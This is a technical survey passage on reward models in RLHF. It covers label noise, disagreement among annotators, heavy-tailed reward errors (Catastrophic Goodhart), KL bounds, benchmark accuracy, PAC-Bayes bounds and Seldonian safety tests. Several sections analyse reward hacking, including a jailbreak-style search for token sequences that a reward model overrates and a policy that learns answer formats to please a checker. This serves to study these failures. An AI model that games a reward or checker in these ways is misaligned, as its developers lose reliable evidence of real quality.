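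The scale of a reward model fitted to comparisons depends partly on how carefully people choose. If annotators hurry and all their choices move closer to 50–50, the fitted rewards shrink, just as they would if the responses were closer in quality. With the same KL penalty, the tuned policy then stays closer to the reference policy.

With only one label per pair, the scale of the fitted rewards may not be finite. Widening the gap between the two responses' rewards always makes the recorded choice more probable, so the best fit is an infinite gap. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit rewards tend to grow in this way, and that even the preferred responses sometimes lose nearly all their probability. Its remedy is to train the policy to match the scores of a separate reward model. The χPO theorem rules out the problem by assuming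 a limit on reward differences.

### Labels flipped at a known rate

If annotators click the wrong button on a random fraction η of comparisons, a response that should win with probability P instead wins with probability P + (1 − 2P)η. *ROPO* (2024) proves that ordinary DPO learns this second probability. With η = 0.2, a 90% preference becomes a 74% preference in the labels, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0. The policy still favors the same response, but less strongly.

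*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for the flips, assuming the developer knows their rate ε. Let m be the margin of the recorded winner and ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)) the usual DPO loss. The corrected loss is

[ (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε).

The corrected loss has the same average as DPO's loss on clean labels. Averaging over the possible flip cancels the terms for the wrong label and leaves the right one with a coefficient of ((1 − ε)² − ε²) / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

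The correction amplifies noise more as the noise rate ε rises. The two weights are 1.33 and −0.33 at ε = 0.2, but 3 and −2 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), rates between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real annotation noise.

The corrected loss averages out to the correct value over many labels per pair, but a typical dataset has only one label per pair. For a single comparison, the corrected loss keeps falling as the margin grows, by about a third of a point per unit of margin at ε = 0.2, whereas ordinary DPO's loss flattens out. A flexible policy can therefore push the corrected loss toward minus infinity by becoming extremely confident in every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Limiting parameter size or stopping early prevents this. Unlike the corrected loss, Jian and Yang's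 cap on label flips keeps margins moderate.

Overestimating the flip rate causes the same problem even with unlimited labels. Suppose the developer assumes 20% when the rate is 10%. A response that truly wins 90% of the time wins 82% of the recorded comparisons, and the correction converts this to 103%, which no finite margin can match.

Real disagreements with the labels also don't look like uniform random flips. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open-source reward model and the 160,800 helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in its training data. The model ranked 26% of the pairs against the human label. When GPT-4 Turbo labeled the pairs, it agreed with the humans on 86% of those the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training on this dataset, but on only 34% of those the reward model had ranked incorrectly both times. The disagreements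 are concentrated on ambiguous pairs, so no single rate describes them.

### One reward for people who disagree

Suppose half of users value response a above response b by 4 points, and the other half value them equally. The average gap is 2 points. The first half choose a in 98% of comparisons and the second half in 50%, so a wins 74% of all comparisons, which the Bradley–Terry formula converts to a gap of only 1.05 points.

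The first half of users value a third response, c, 4 points below b, and the second half value it the same as b. The comparison of b with c also implies a reward gap of 1.05, so a should lead c by 2.10. But a beats c only 75% of the time, which implies a gap of 1.10. No single reward function fits all three comparisons, even though each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula exactly.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss in average utility with a ratio called distortion. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. Distortion is the best possible average utility divided by the average utility that the tuned policy achieves, in the worst case over all populations. Users choose one response over another with probability σ(s · difference in utility), where s measures how sharply their choices reflect their utilities.

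If each user provides only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(s/2) · (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is 2.5 at s = 5. An example shows where the loss comes from. About 20% of users value response a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. At s = 5, a wins half of its comparisons with each of the others, because the minority almost always choose it and the majority choose against it only slightly more often than not. Its average utility is 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the others. Every comparison is a coin flip, so the data can't identify a, and with many responses a method that guesses will usually miss it.

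Without a KL constraint, RLHF's distortion is at most the square of this minimum, or 6.4 at s = 5. A KL constraint can make the distortion far worse. Take s = 10 and suppose that 9,997 users in 10,000 value response a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, while the other three value only b. Almost every comparison in the data involves c. Response c nearly always wins, but because of those three users, b beats it slightly more often than a does. The fitted reward therefore ranks b above a.

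If the reference policy gives a and b half the time each and c with probability 10⁻²⁶⁰, a KL budget of 0.69 nats can't raise c's probability noticeably. RLHF uses the budget to move nearly all the probability to b, which has an average utility of 0.0003. Moving it to a would have given 0.1, over 300 times as much. Gölz and colleagues prove that this ratio can grow exponentially with s. They also show that Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy that no other policy within the KL budget would beat in head-to-head comparisons, always achieves the minimum distortion.

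This example requires an enormous mismatch between the preference data, where c is extremely common, and the reference policy, which almost never produces it. In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch causes the exponential growth. If B is an upper limit on the log density ratio between the two distributions, the distortion of RLHF with clipped rewards grows like s · B in a representative range of KL penalties, ignoring logarithmic factors. With no mismatch, it grows like s, which is the best possible up to a constant. According to the paper, the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

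This is a reason to collect comparisons on the reference policy's own responses. A developer who reuses comparisons of another model's long answers could have a B of 100 or more. But the guarantee is weak even in the best case. At s = 10, a policy with the minimum distortion of 5 may achieve only a fifth of the best average utility.

The ratio also depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which comparisons can't determine. In the example with a 20% minority, adding 1 to every utility raises the averages from 0.20 and 0.08 to 1.20 and 1.08. The gap stays at 0.12, but the ratio falls from 2.5 to about 1.1.

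### Rare but enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They show that the KL penalty's protection depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as it does for stock returns. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target there are policies whose average proxy reward exceeds it and whose KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

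The proof constructs such a policy. Choose a cutoff t and let q be the reference policy's probability of giving a response whose proxy reward exceeds t. Raise this probability to c/t, multiplying the probability of every response above the cutoff by the same factor. Each of these responses scores at least t, so the average proxy reward rises by at least about c. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log(1/q).

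For an exponential tail, log(1/q) grows in proportion to the cutoff t, so the KL divergence needed for a given gain doesn't shrink to zero as t rises. For a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so a higher cutoff achieves the same gain with less KL divergence.

The table shows this calculation for c = 10 and a proxy reward that exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The last column shows the most that the true reward could rise at the same KL divergence if it were normally distributed with the same standard deviation as the proxy.

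| Cutoff | Share above it, before and after | KL | Rise in proxy reward | Largest possible rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶, 10% | 1.06 | 15 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹, 1% | 0.15 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸, 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 | 0.02 |

The developer would see a large gain in proxy reward and almost no KL divergence, while users would get nearly the same responses as before. This part of the result holds even if the error depends on the true reward.

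The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary KL penalty, both the reward and the KL divergence would probably grow, which leaves room for real improvement. They are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget, where making a few hacked responses more extreme uses less of the budget than improving all the others. A bounded reward, such as the output of a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, removes the problem. But bounding the reward can introduce other errors. For example, a trading system with clipped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

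If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the result is much better. The optimal KL-penalized policy weights each response by exp(proxy/β), which equals exp(true reward/β) times exp(error/β). Because the error is independent of the true reward, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of the true reward. If both are normally distributed with variance 1, the true reward rises by 1/β and the proxy by 2/β. Half of the proxy's gain comes from error, but weakening the penalty always raises the true reward. Kwa and colleagues state that if the true reward is unbounded, its gain has no limit as β approaches zero.

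That theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than light tails as the paper defines them. The definition includes exponential tails, but with a tail that falls like e^(−x), the average of exp(proxy/β) is infinite when β is below 1. The penalized objective then has no finite maximum, so there is no optimal policy.

Independence is the assumption less likely to hold in practice. Under these conditions, true reward never falls as optimization continues, yet Gao and colleagues observed a fall in gold reward. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the reward model's errors depend on response quality, since responses with large errors tend to have features that people dislike.

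An error that averages zero at every level of quality isn't enough to guarantee unlimited improvement either. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad responses but noisy for those within one standard deviation of the average. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then mostly finds responses in the noisy range whose errors happen to be large and positive. Kwa and colleagues say the true reward approaches 0 as selection gets stronger. It actually approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, but the improvement is still limited.

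### Testing two reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated texts looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

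Another test used an optimization method designed for jailbreaking to search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. A policy that output the best sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, but its average reward would rise by only about 0.02. The search therefore didn't find the kind of exploit that the theorem describes, which gains a lot of reward with little KL divergence.

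The evidence favors light tails, but only over the range that the samples cover. A sample of 16,000 texts can show events down to a probability of about 1 in 16,000, but tuned policies can concentrate on far rarer responses. The search went further into the tail but covered only a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The tests also measured the reward rather than its error, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed too.

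### The square-root-of-KL law

In experiments, proxy reward tends to rise with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, shows that this is a ceiling that no training algorithm can exceed, provided that the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy. Sub-Gaussian means that its tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with some standard deviation σ, or formally that

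log E₀[exp(λ(r − mean))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every λ.

Putting this into the Donsker–Varadhan inequality gives a rise in reward of at most KL/λ + λσ²/2. The best choice of λ turns this into

rise in average reward ≤ σ · √(2 KL).

For best-of-n sampling, Mroueh proves that the KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 16, the resulting bound on the rise in average reward is 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual rise for normally distributed rewards is 1.77. With n = 800, the bound is 3.4 and the actual rise is 3.2, so the bound is nearly tight.

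Bounded rewards are automatically sub-Gaussian, but Mroueh points out that most reward models end in a linear layer whose output is unbounded. Being sub-Gaussian is also a stricter requirement than having a light tail. An exponential tail, for example, is light but not sub-Gaussian, and it allows the reward to rise faster than the square root of the KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues showed that a heavy tail allows the reward to rise by any amount.

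The law is more useful for safety when applied to the reward model's error. In a later version of the paper, Mroueh and Nitsure extend the bound to gold reward and find that overestimation by the proxy reduces the improvement. Suppose the errors average zero and are sub-Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1. At 27 nats, proxy reward can rise by up to 7.3, with at most 3.7 of that coming from errors. If proxy reward rises that far, the true gain is at least 3.6, provided the assumption about the errors holds on responses too rare to sample.

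### How well benchmark accuracy predicts the tuned policy

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks the right response highest in a pair or set. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model with perfect accuracy can still teach a policy arbitrarily slowly. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses that the policy is likely to produce, the reward variance is low and the training objective is almost flat. As the variance falls, the time needed for a fixed improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by 10.

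A test of this used six reward models to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, with the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. Five differed in how much of their training data came from the policy. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores compressed, which preserved their ranking but reduced their variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
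|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of data from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the prompts, the rise in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. It correlated at 0.94 with an average of the variance and accuracy on both kinds of response. The negative correlation depends heavily on the compressed model. The other five models rank in exactly the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's responses, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two among those models.

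The result also concerns the speed of training more than its endpoint. For the first few passes, training on some proxies gave a higher true reward than training on ArmoRM itself, but with a proxy the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Policies trained on more accurate reward models usually reached a given true reward at a lower KL divergence. In a second experiment, the public reward model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward but not in true reward, because it was too inaccurate.

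Accuracy is a better guide to best-of-N sampling, which uses only the reward model's ranking of responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick one correct response out of four. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests. Across the models, the average benchmark score and the average test score had a correlation of 0.87.

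The correlation between benchmark score and policy quality weakened when Malik and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO against 17 reward models. A very low score did predict a worse policy, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similar policies if they matched the training setup. Reward models built from a different base model than the policy, or trained on different prompts, led to markedly worse policies, and some of these reward models had among the highest scores. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than use the model itself.

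How well a reward model's accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance also depends on the test prompts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained the same starting policy with GRPO against 17 reward models and tested the resulting policies on questions about different cultures. The reward models' accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural questions explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, compared with less than 10% for their accuracy on a translated general benchmark. Both benchmarks measure plain accuracy, so a benchmark that matches the task can be informative without a new metric.

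*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks instead at the reasons that generative reward models write before choosing a response. Two such models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. When RRM-32B chose correctly, its reason didn't match the reference explanation 37–62% of the time, compared with 20–40% for Qwen3-14B. In one of the paper's examples, a reward model correctly chooses a sympathetic reply but gives its bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on such judgments can learn to write bullet points.

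Lai and colleagues define a fidelity score, the share of cases in which a judge's choice and reason are both right. The table shows how fidelity and plain accuracy each correlate with the tuned policy's average performance. The last two columns leave out RRM-32B and use the published scores of the other six judges.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all judges | Fidelity, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
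|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity predicts better than accuracy in every row, but accuracy appears to fail mostly because of one judge. Developers most need to catch judges like this one, whose benchmark scores showed no sign of a problem. The exact correlations are uncertain because there are only six or seven judges, and Lai and colleagues trained two of them specifically to give better reasons. The reference explanations and the decisions about whether reasons match them also come mostly from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro.

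### Why average accuracy doesn't fit any of the bounds

The bounds depend on the size of the reward model's errors, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose true rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the reward model adds independent errors with the same standard deviation. It ranks 75% of pairs correctly, and e is 0.2. If both standard deviations are 0.02 instead, accuracy is still 75%, but e is 0.02 and the term C·e is ten times smaller. A reward model that halves every difference between rewards has perfect accuracy, but its e is 0.1 when the true standard deviation is 0.2.

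An average over pairs is also a poor measure of errors on rare responses, which matter for bounds that depend on tails or total error. The guarantee from Laidlaw and colleagues requires a correlation, which depends on the sizes of the rewards as well as their order. Some theorems assume realizability, but a network can have high accuracy even when it can't represent the true reward, as the answer-length example shows.

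One of the six parts of *RewardBench 2* tests slightly more than ranking. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and a reward model does well if the gap between its rewards for correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among its rewards for the correct ones. This tests the relative sizes of reward differences, but it doesn't measure the distance from a true reward.

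Repeated labels could measure reward differences directly if annotators share one reward and follow the Bradley–Terry formula. If 100 people compare the same two responses and 73 choose the first, the estimated difference is about 1.0, with a standard error of 0.2. If 99 choose it, the estimate is about 4.6, but the standard error is 1.0, because one more vote for the second response would lower the estimate by 0.7. Large differences are thus the hardest to measure this way, and absolute ratings would be more useful for them.

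## Bounds on a trained policy's score on new prompts

A developer who can't establish how accurate a reward is can still seek a weaker guarantee, a lower bound on the score that the same checker would give the policy's answers to new prompts. The theorems in this section deal only with overfitting to the training prompts. Unlike the bounds of Tang and colleagues, they don't include a term for the gap between proxy and true reward.

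PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct" Bayes) compression bounds limit how much a fine-tuned policy can have overfit, based on the number of bits needed to describe what fine-tuning changed. An update that takes few bits to describe can't store much about particular prompts, so the policy's training score has to be close to its score on new prompts from the same source.

### From bits to a bound

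If a developer picks an update before seeing any prompts, and scores lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the update's average score on m random prompts exceeds its long-run average by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). This argument doesn't apply after training on those prompts, because training picks an update that does well on them, so the bound has to hold for every possible update at once.

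The proof divides the allowed failure probability δ among the updates in unequal shares. Before seeing the prompts, the developer fixes a code that writes each update as a string of bits. An update with a string of C bits gets a share of about δ · 2^(−C), and the shares add up to at most δ as long as no string is the beginning of another. Setting exp(−2mt²) equal to the share gives

t = √( (C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2m ).

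Each extra bit adds 0.69 to the numerator. The developer has to choose the code before seeing the data. Otherwise, they could train any policy and then assign it the string "0".

General PAC-Bayes theory uses a prior, which is a distribution over models fixed before training, and a posterior, which is the distribution that training produces. The penalty contains the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. If the posterior is a single model, this divergence is minus the log of the model's prior probability, and a prior probability of 2^(−C) gives the formula above.

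*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) applied the idea to image classifiers of practical size, but described its bounds as far from tight. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first informative bounds for language models, with up to about 800 million parameters. They counted a bound as vacuous if it was no better than random guessing. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) gave bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters, and noted that the models behind the earlier bounds wrote poor text. These language-model bounds concern pretraining, where the code has to describe everything the model learned. After fine-tuning, the code only has to describe the change from the base model.

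### Random responses from fixed noise

In July 2026, Zhu and colleagues extended compression bounds to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This is difficult because a policy samples its responses from a distribution that changes with the update. They use the Gumbel-max trick to separate the randomness from the policy. For each possible next token, the computer draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is fixed and bell-like, and adds it to the token's log-probability. The token with the highest total comes next. This method selects each token with exactly its original probability.

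For example, suppose a policy gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, with log-probabilities of −0.36 and −1.20. If the noise is 0.1 for "yes" and 1.2 for "no", adding it gives totals of −0.26 and 0.00, so the policy answers "no", which has the higher total. An updated policy that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 would answer "yes" with the same noise. Because the response is a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the update, and the noise doesn't depend on the update, the argument for random prompts also works for random noise.

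Theorem 1 combines the two. Let m be the number of prompts, n the number of responses sampled for each, and C the number of bits in the update. For scores between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every update satisfies

> average score on new prompts ≥ average score on the m prompts − (1 + 1/√n) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

The term 2 ln C accounts for specifying the string's length. The table gives the penalty for 10,000 prompts, 100 responses per prompt and δ = 0.05.

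| Size of the update | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.07 |
| 1,000 bits | 0.21 |
| 7,726 bits | 0.57 |
| 24,000 bits (3 kilobytes) | 1.00 |
| 160 million bits | 82 |

The last row is an ordinary adapter with 10 million 16-bit weights, which developers add to a base model and train while the base model stays frozen. Its penalty is 82, so the bound gives no information about a score that can only range from 0 to 1. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 would take about 6.7 billion prompts.

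The factor 1 + 1/√n is slightly larger than necessary in practice. If the developer samples the evaluation responses after training, the noise in those responses can't have influenced the choice of update. The error from sampling responses then needs no allowance for compression, and the penalty for the 100-bit update falls from 0.071 to 0.065.

### A large teacher and a tiny student

The theorem depends on the final update, not on how the developer found it, so Zhu and colleagues explore with a large adapter first. Starting from Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, they train a teacher on the verifier's rewards with a standard adapter and no KL penalty. A much smaller student then learns from the teacher by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and the teacher's probabilities provide a training signal at every token. This signal is much richer than the verifier's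 single score for a whole response.

The student uses TinyLoRA, which changes each weight matrix only along a few directions. The base model's weights and a fixed random seed determine the directions, so the code doesn't have to describe them. Training chooses 16 numbers for each of 249 matrices, 3,984 in all. Zhu and colleagues then round every number to one of five levels and compress the result. The code also includes the five levels (80 bits) and which of ten rounding schemes they used (4 bits). The updates take between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than 1,000 bytes.

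The students keep 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. Training the tiny adapter directly on the verifier's rewards lowers the bound by 15% on average. An ordinary adapter on the same model gives a vacuous bound, however coarsely its weights are rounded. With a smaller base model of 2 billion parameters and the smallest ordinary adapter, the bounds fall below the base model's own accuracy.

### Four domains

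The datasets cover mathematics, programming, general knowledge and Text-to-SQL, in which the policy turns a question into a database query. Zhu and colleagues estimated each student's accuracy from 4,096 random prompts with 64 responses per prompt, which adds a sampling term of 2.2 points. The bounds are 6–11 points below the students' measured accuracy and 9–51 points above the base model's. The base model's accuracy is also an estimate, but an error of two or three points wouldn't cancel even the smallest gain, 9 points.

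Their formula reproduces the reported range of gaps, as the fourth column shows.

| Domain | Prompts | Bits | Gap, in points | Gap counting only 25,600 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 | 38.7 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 | 26.6 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 | 27.5 |
| Text-to-SQL | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 | 39.3 |

The last column matters because training used only a small part of each dataset. The teacher and the student each trained for 200 steps on 64 prompts per step, so together they saw at most 25,600 prompts. Under the theorem, m can also include the rest of the dataset because those prompts come from the same source. But the bounds are tight mainly because of prompts the policy never trained on, which could have served as a test set.

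Two details make the reported bounds slightly optimistic. Zhu and colleagues report the tightest bound among ten rounding schemes. The 4 extra bits account for this choice in the compression penalty but not in the sampling term. If they scored all ten versions on the same 4,096 prompts, that term should be about 0.6 points larger. For Text-to-SQL, they also bound the three-level training reward, which runs from −1 to 1. They report a gap of 0.08, but the wider range doubles every penalty, so the formula gives 0.12. The bounds would still be far from vacuous after either correction.

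### What the floor applies to

Only the compressed student has a certificate. The teacher's update is 14,796 times larger on average, which multiplies the compression penalty by about 120 and makes the theorem's bound for the teacher uninformative. A developer who wants the guarantee therefore has to deploy the student, which is less accurate. The guarantee also holds only if the sampling settings stay the same, because changing the temperature or length limit changes the policy.

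New prompts have to come from the same source as the old ones, and what counts as the same source isn't always obvious. The Text-to-SQL dataset has about 150 questions for each of 16,583 databases. The theorem covers new questions about those databases, but not questions about a customer's own database. To cover new databases drawn from the same source, the developer would have to treat each database, rather than each question, as one independent sample. This reduces the number of samples, m, to 16,583 and raises the compression penalty from about 4 points to 46.

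For a known change of domain, Zhu and colleagues prove a second theorem that uses labelled prompts from the new domain. It is an ordinary test-set bound, with no compression term, because training never used the new prompts. They tested each student on the other three domains, and nine of the twelve floors were above the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student improved by 25.9 points on general knowledge, while the Text-to-SQL student's floor in mathematics was 4 points below the base model.

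Even on familiar prompts, the lower bound applies to the checker's verdict, which can differ from whether the answer is actually correct. A database query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the reference query, but a wrong query can do this by chance on a single database. A general-knowledge answer counts only if it appears in a box and matches the reference exactly, so a policy can raise its score by learning to put its answers in a box.

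The base model must also be independent of the prompts used for the bound. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, explain that it may contain general knowledge of the subject, but the developer has to fix it without using those prompts. Public datasets may break this condition. Qwen3.5-4B dates from February 2026, and several of the datasets are older, including the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 2021. If pretraining included those questions and answers, memorized answers would raise the measured accuracy without adding to the bit count. A test set from the same public data would have the same flaw. Prompts written after the base model's release would avoid it for both the bound and the test set.

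### A fresh test set

The plain alternative is to hold back 2,000 prompts, train on the rest, and score the finished policy once on each held-back prompt. Hoeffding's inequality then gives a margin of

√( ln(1/δ) / (2 · 2,000) ) = 0.027 at δ = 0.05.

That is less than half the penalty for a 100-bit update with 10,000 prompts, and it applies to a policy of any size. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the exact binomial calculation is tighter still. A policy that gets 1,800 of the 2,000 right has a floor of 88.8%, only 1.2 points below its measured accuracy. (Tests that decide whether a model is released use the same kind of reasoning.)

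If Zhu and colleagues had used 4,096 held-out prompts, again with 64 responses per prompt, the margin would have been 2.4 points. This is tighter than the compression bound in every domain, and it would also have applied to the teachers.

In earlier work, Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025, *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*) reexamined fourteen published PAC-Bayes bounds for image classifiers and also found that a plain test-set bound was tighter in thirteen cases. Many of the published results used part of the data to choose the prior and the rest to compute the bound. The prior was already so good that the final training step hardly changed the model, so the rest of the data was in effect a test set.

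### What compression adds

Defenders of PAC-Bayes reply that a test set takes examples away from training. *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks* (2021) argues that a developer could use every example for both training and certification. This matters most when labels are scarce. In *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) obtained informative bounds from as few as 100 examples, in some cases with a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their method learns only how much each of several existing models contributes to a merged model, so the number of learned values doesn't grow with the size of the models.

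Lamb and colleagues argue this using safety judges, which are models that label responses as safe or unsafe. In their smallest version, a judge with 8 billion parameters learns one number for each of its 32 layers. These numbers take 2 bits each and share a 16-bit scale, for a total of 80 bits. The table gives results for a judge with 1 billion parameters, using the version with the tightest bound on each dataset.

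| Dataset | Examples | Measured error | Guaranteed limit on error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

Ordinary adapters gave vacuous bounds on all four datasets, even with 300,000 examples.

Lamb and colleagues also compared these bounds with test-set bounds, which are computed from held-out data. When they held back very few examples, the compression bound was tighter by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. But the test-set bound became tighter once they held back about 10% of Egida (about 80 examples), about 10% of OpenAI Moderation, or about 1% of Aegis. Holding back a tenth of the data didn't noticeably hurt the judges. Those chosen on a 10% validation set had an average error of 20.9%, compared with 21.7% for those trained on all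 the data and chosen by their compression bound.

PAC-Bayes has no clear advantage on smaller datasets either. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) compared PAC-Bayes with test-set bounds on artificial tasks with 30 to 60 examples, optimizing both the learning methods and the bounds for those tasks. PAC-Bayes was competitive with a common approximate test-set bound, but the exact binomial test-set bound was tighter.

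The argument from scarce data is weakest for verifiable rewards. Once a prompt has a reference answer or a set of unit tests, a program can score any number of responses to it, and existing datasets contain hundreds of thousands of such prompts. The argument is stronger where each label needs a specialist's time.

A second defense of the compression bound is that it holds for all updates at once, so a developer can try any number of versions and keep the best. A test set can also allow for this selection with a modestly wider margin. With 1,000 versions fixed before the test, the margin for 2,000 prompts rises from 0.027 to 0.050.

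The remaining defense is that compression helps explain why a model does well on new data. Lamb and colleagues point out that a test set gives a 1,000-bit adapter and a million-bit adapter the same guarantee if they make the same number of errors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that PAC-Bayes itself explains why a model does well. They prove that, for most such bounds, the best achievable guarantee depends only on how much prior probability falls on models with low training error. A tight bound therefore shows that the prior favored such models, but not why. They attribute the explanation to the idea that compressible models generalize well, which guided the choice of prior.

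If an update of less than 1,000 bytes can reproduce most of a teacher's accuracy in mathematics, the base model probably had most of the necessary ability already, and fine-tuning mainly made it use that ability more reliably. A developer could reach the same conclusion without the theorem by compressing the student and scoring it on a test set.

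## Safety tests with a stated probability of failure

A developer can test a policy on held-out prompts and use the margin of error around its score to decide whether to release it. The developer chooses a measure of harm, a limit on it, and an acceptable probability of releasing a policy that exceeds the limit.

### The Seldonian scheme

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, named such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Let D be the data, a(D) the model that the algorithm returns, and g a measure of undesirable behavior that is positive when a model is unacceptable. A Seldonian algorithm satisfies

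Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Train a candidate on one part.
3. Use the other part to compute an upper confidence bound on g, which the true value exceeds with probability at most δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

"No solution found" counts as safe because the developer can keep using the old model.

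The guarantee applies to the whole procedure, not to a particular model. If training always produces candidates slightly over the limit, the guarantee still holds because at most a fraction δ of them pass the test, but every model that passes is unsafe. Retrying after "no solution found" weakens the guarantee. With ten independent attempts at δ = 0.1, the chance that at least one unsafe candidate passes can reach 65%.

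Thomas and colleagues used the scheme to predict the grades of 43,303 university students from their entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian versions kept the two groups' average errors within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a standard algorithm often returned policies that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, although its reward penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a policy in 200 trials. Thomas and colleagues say the framework can't prevent harms that the user never considered.

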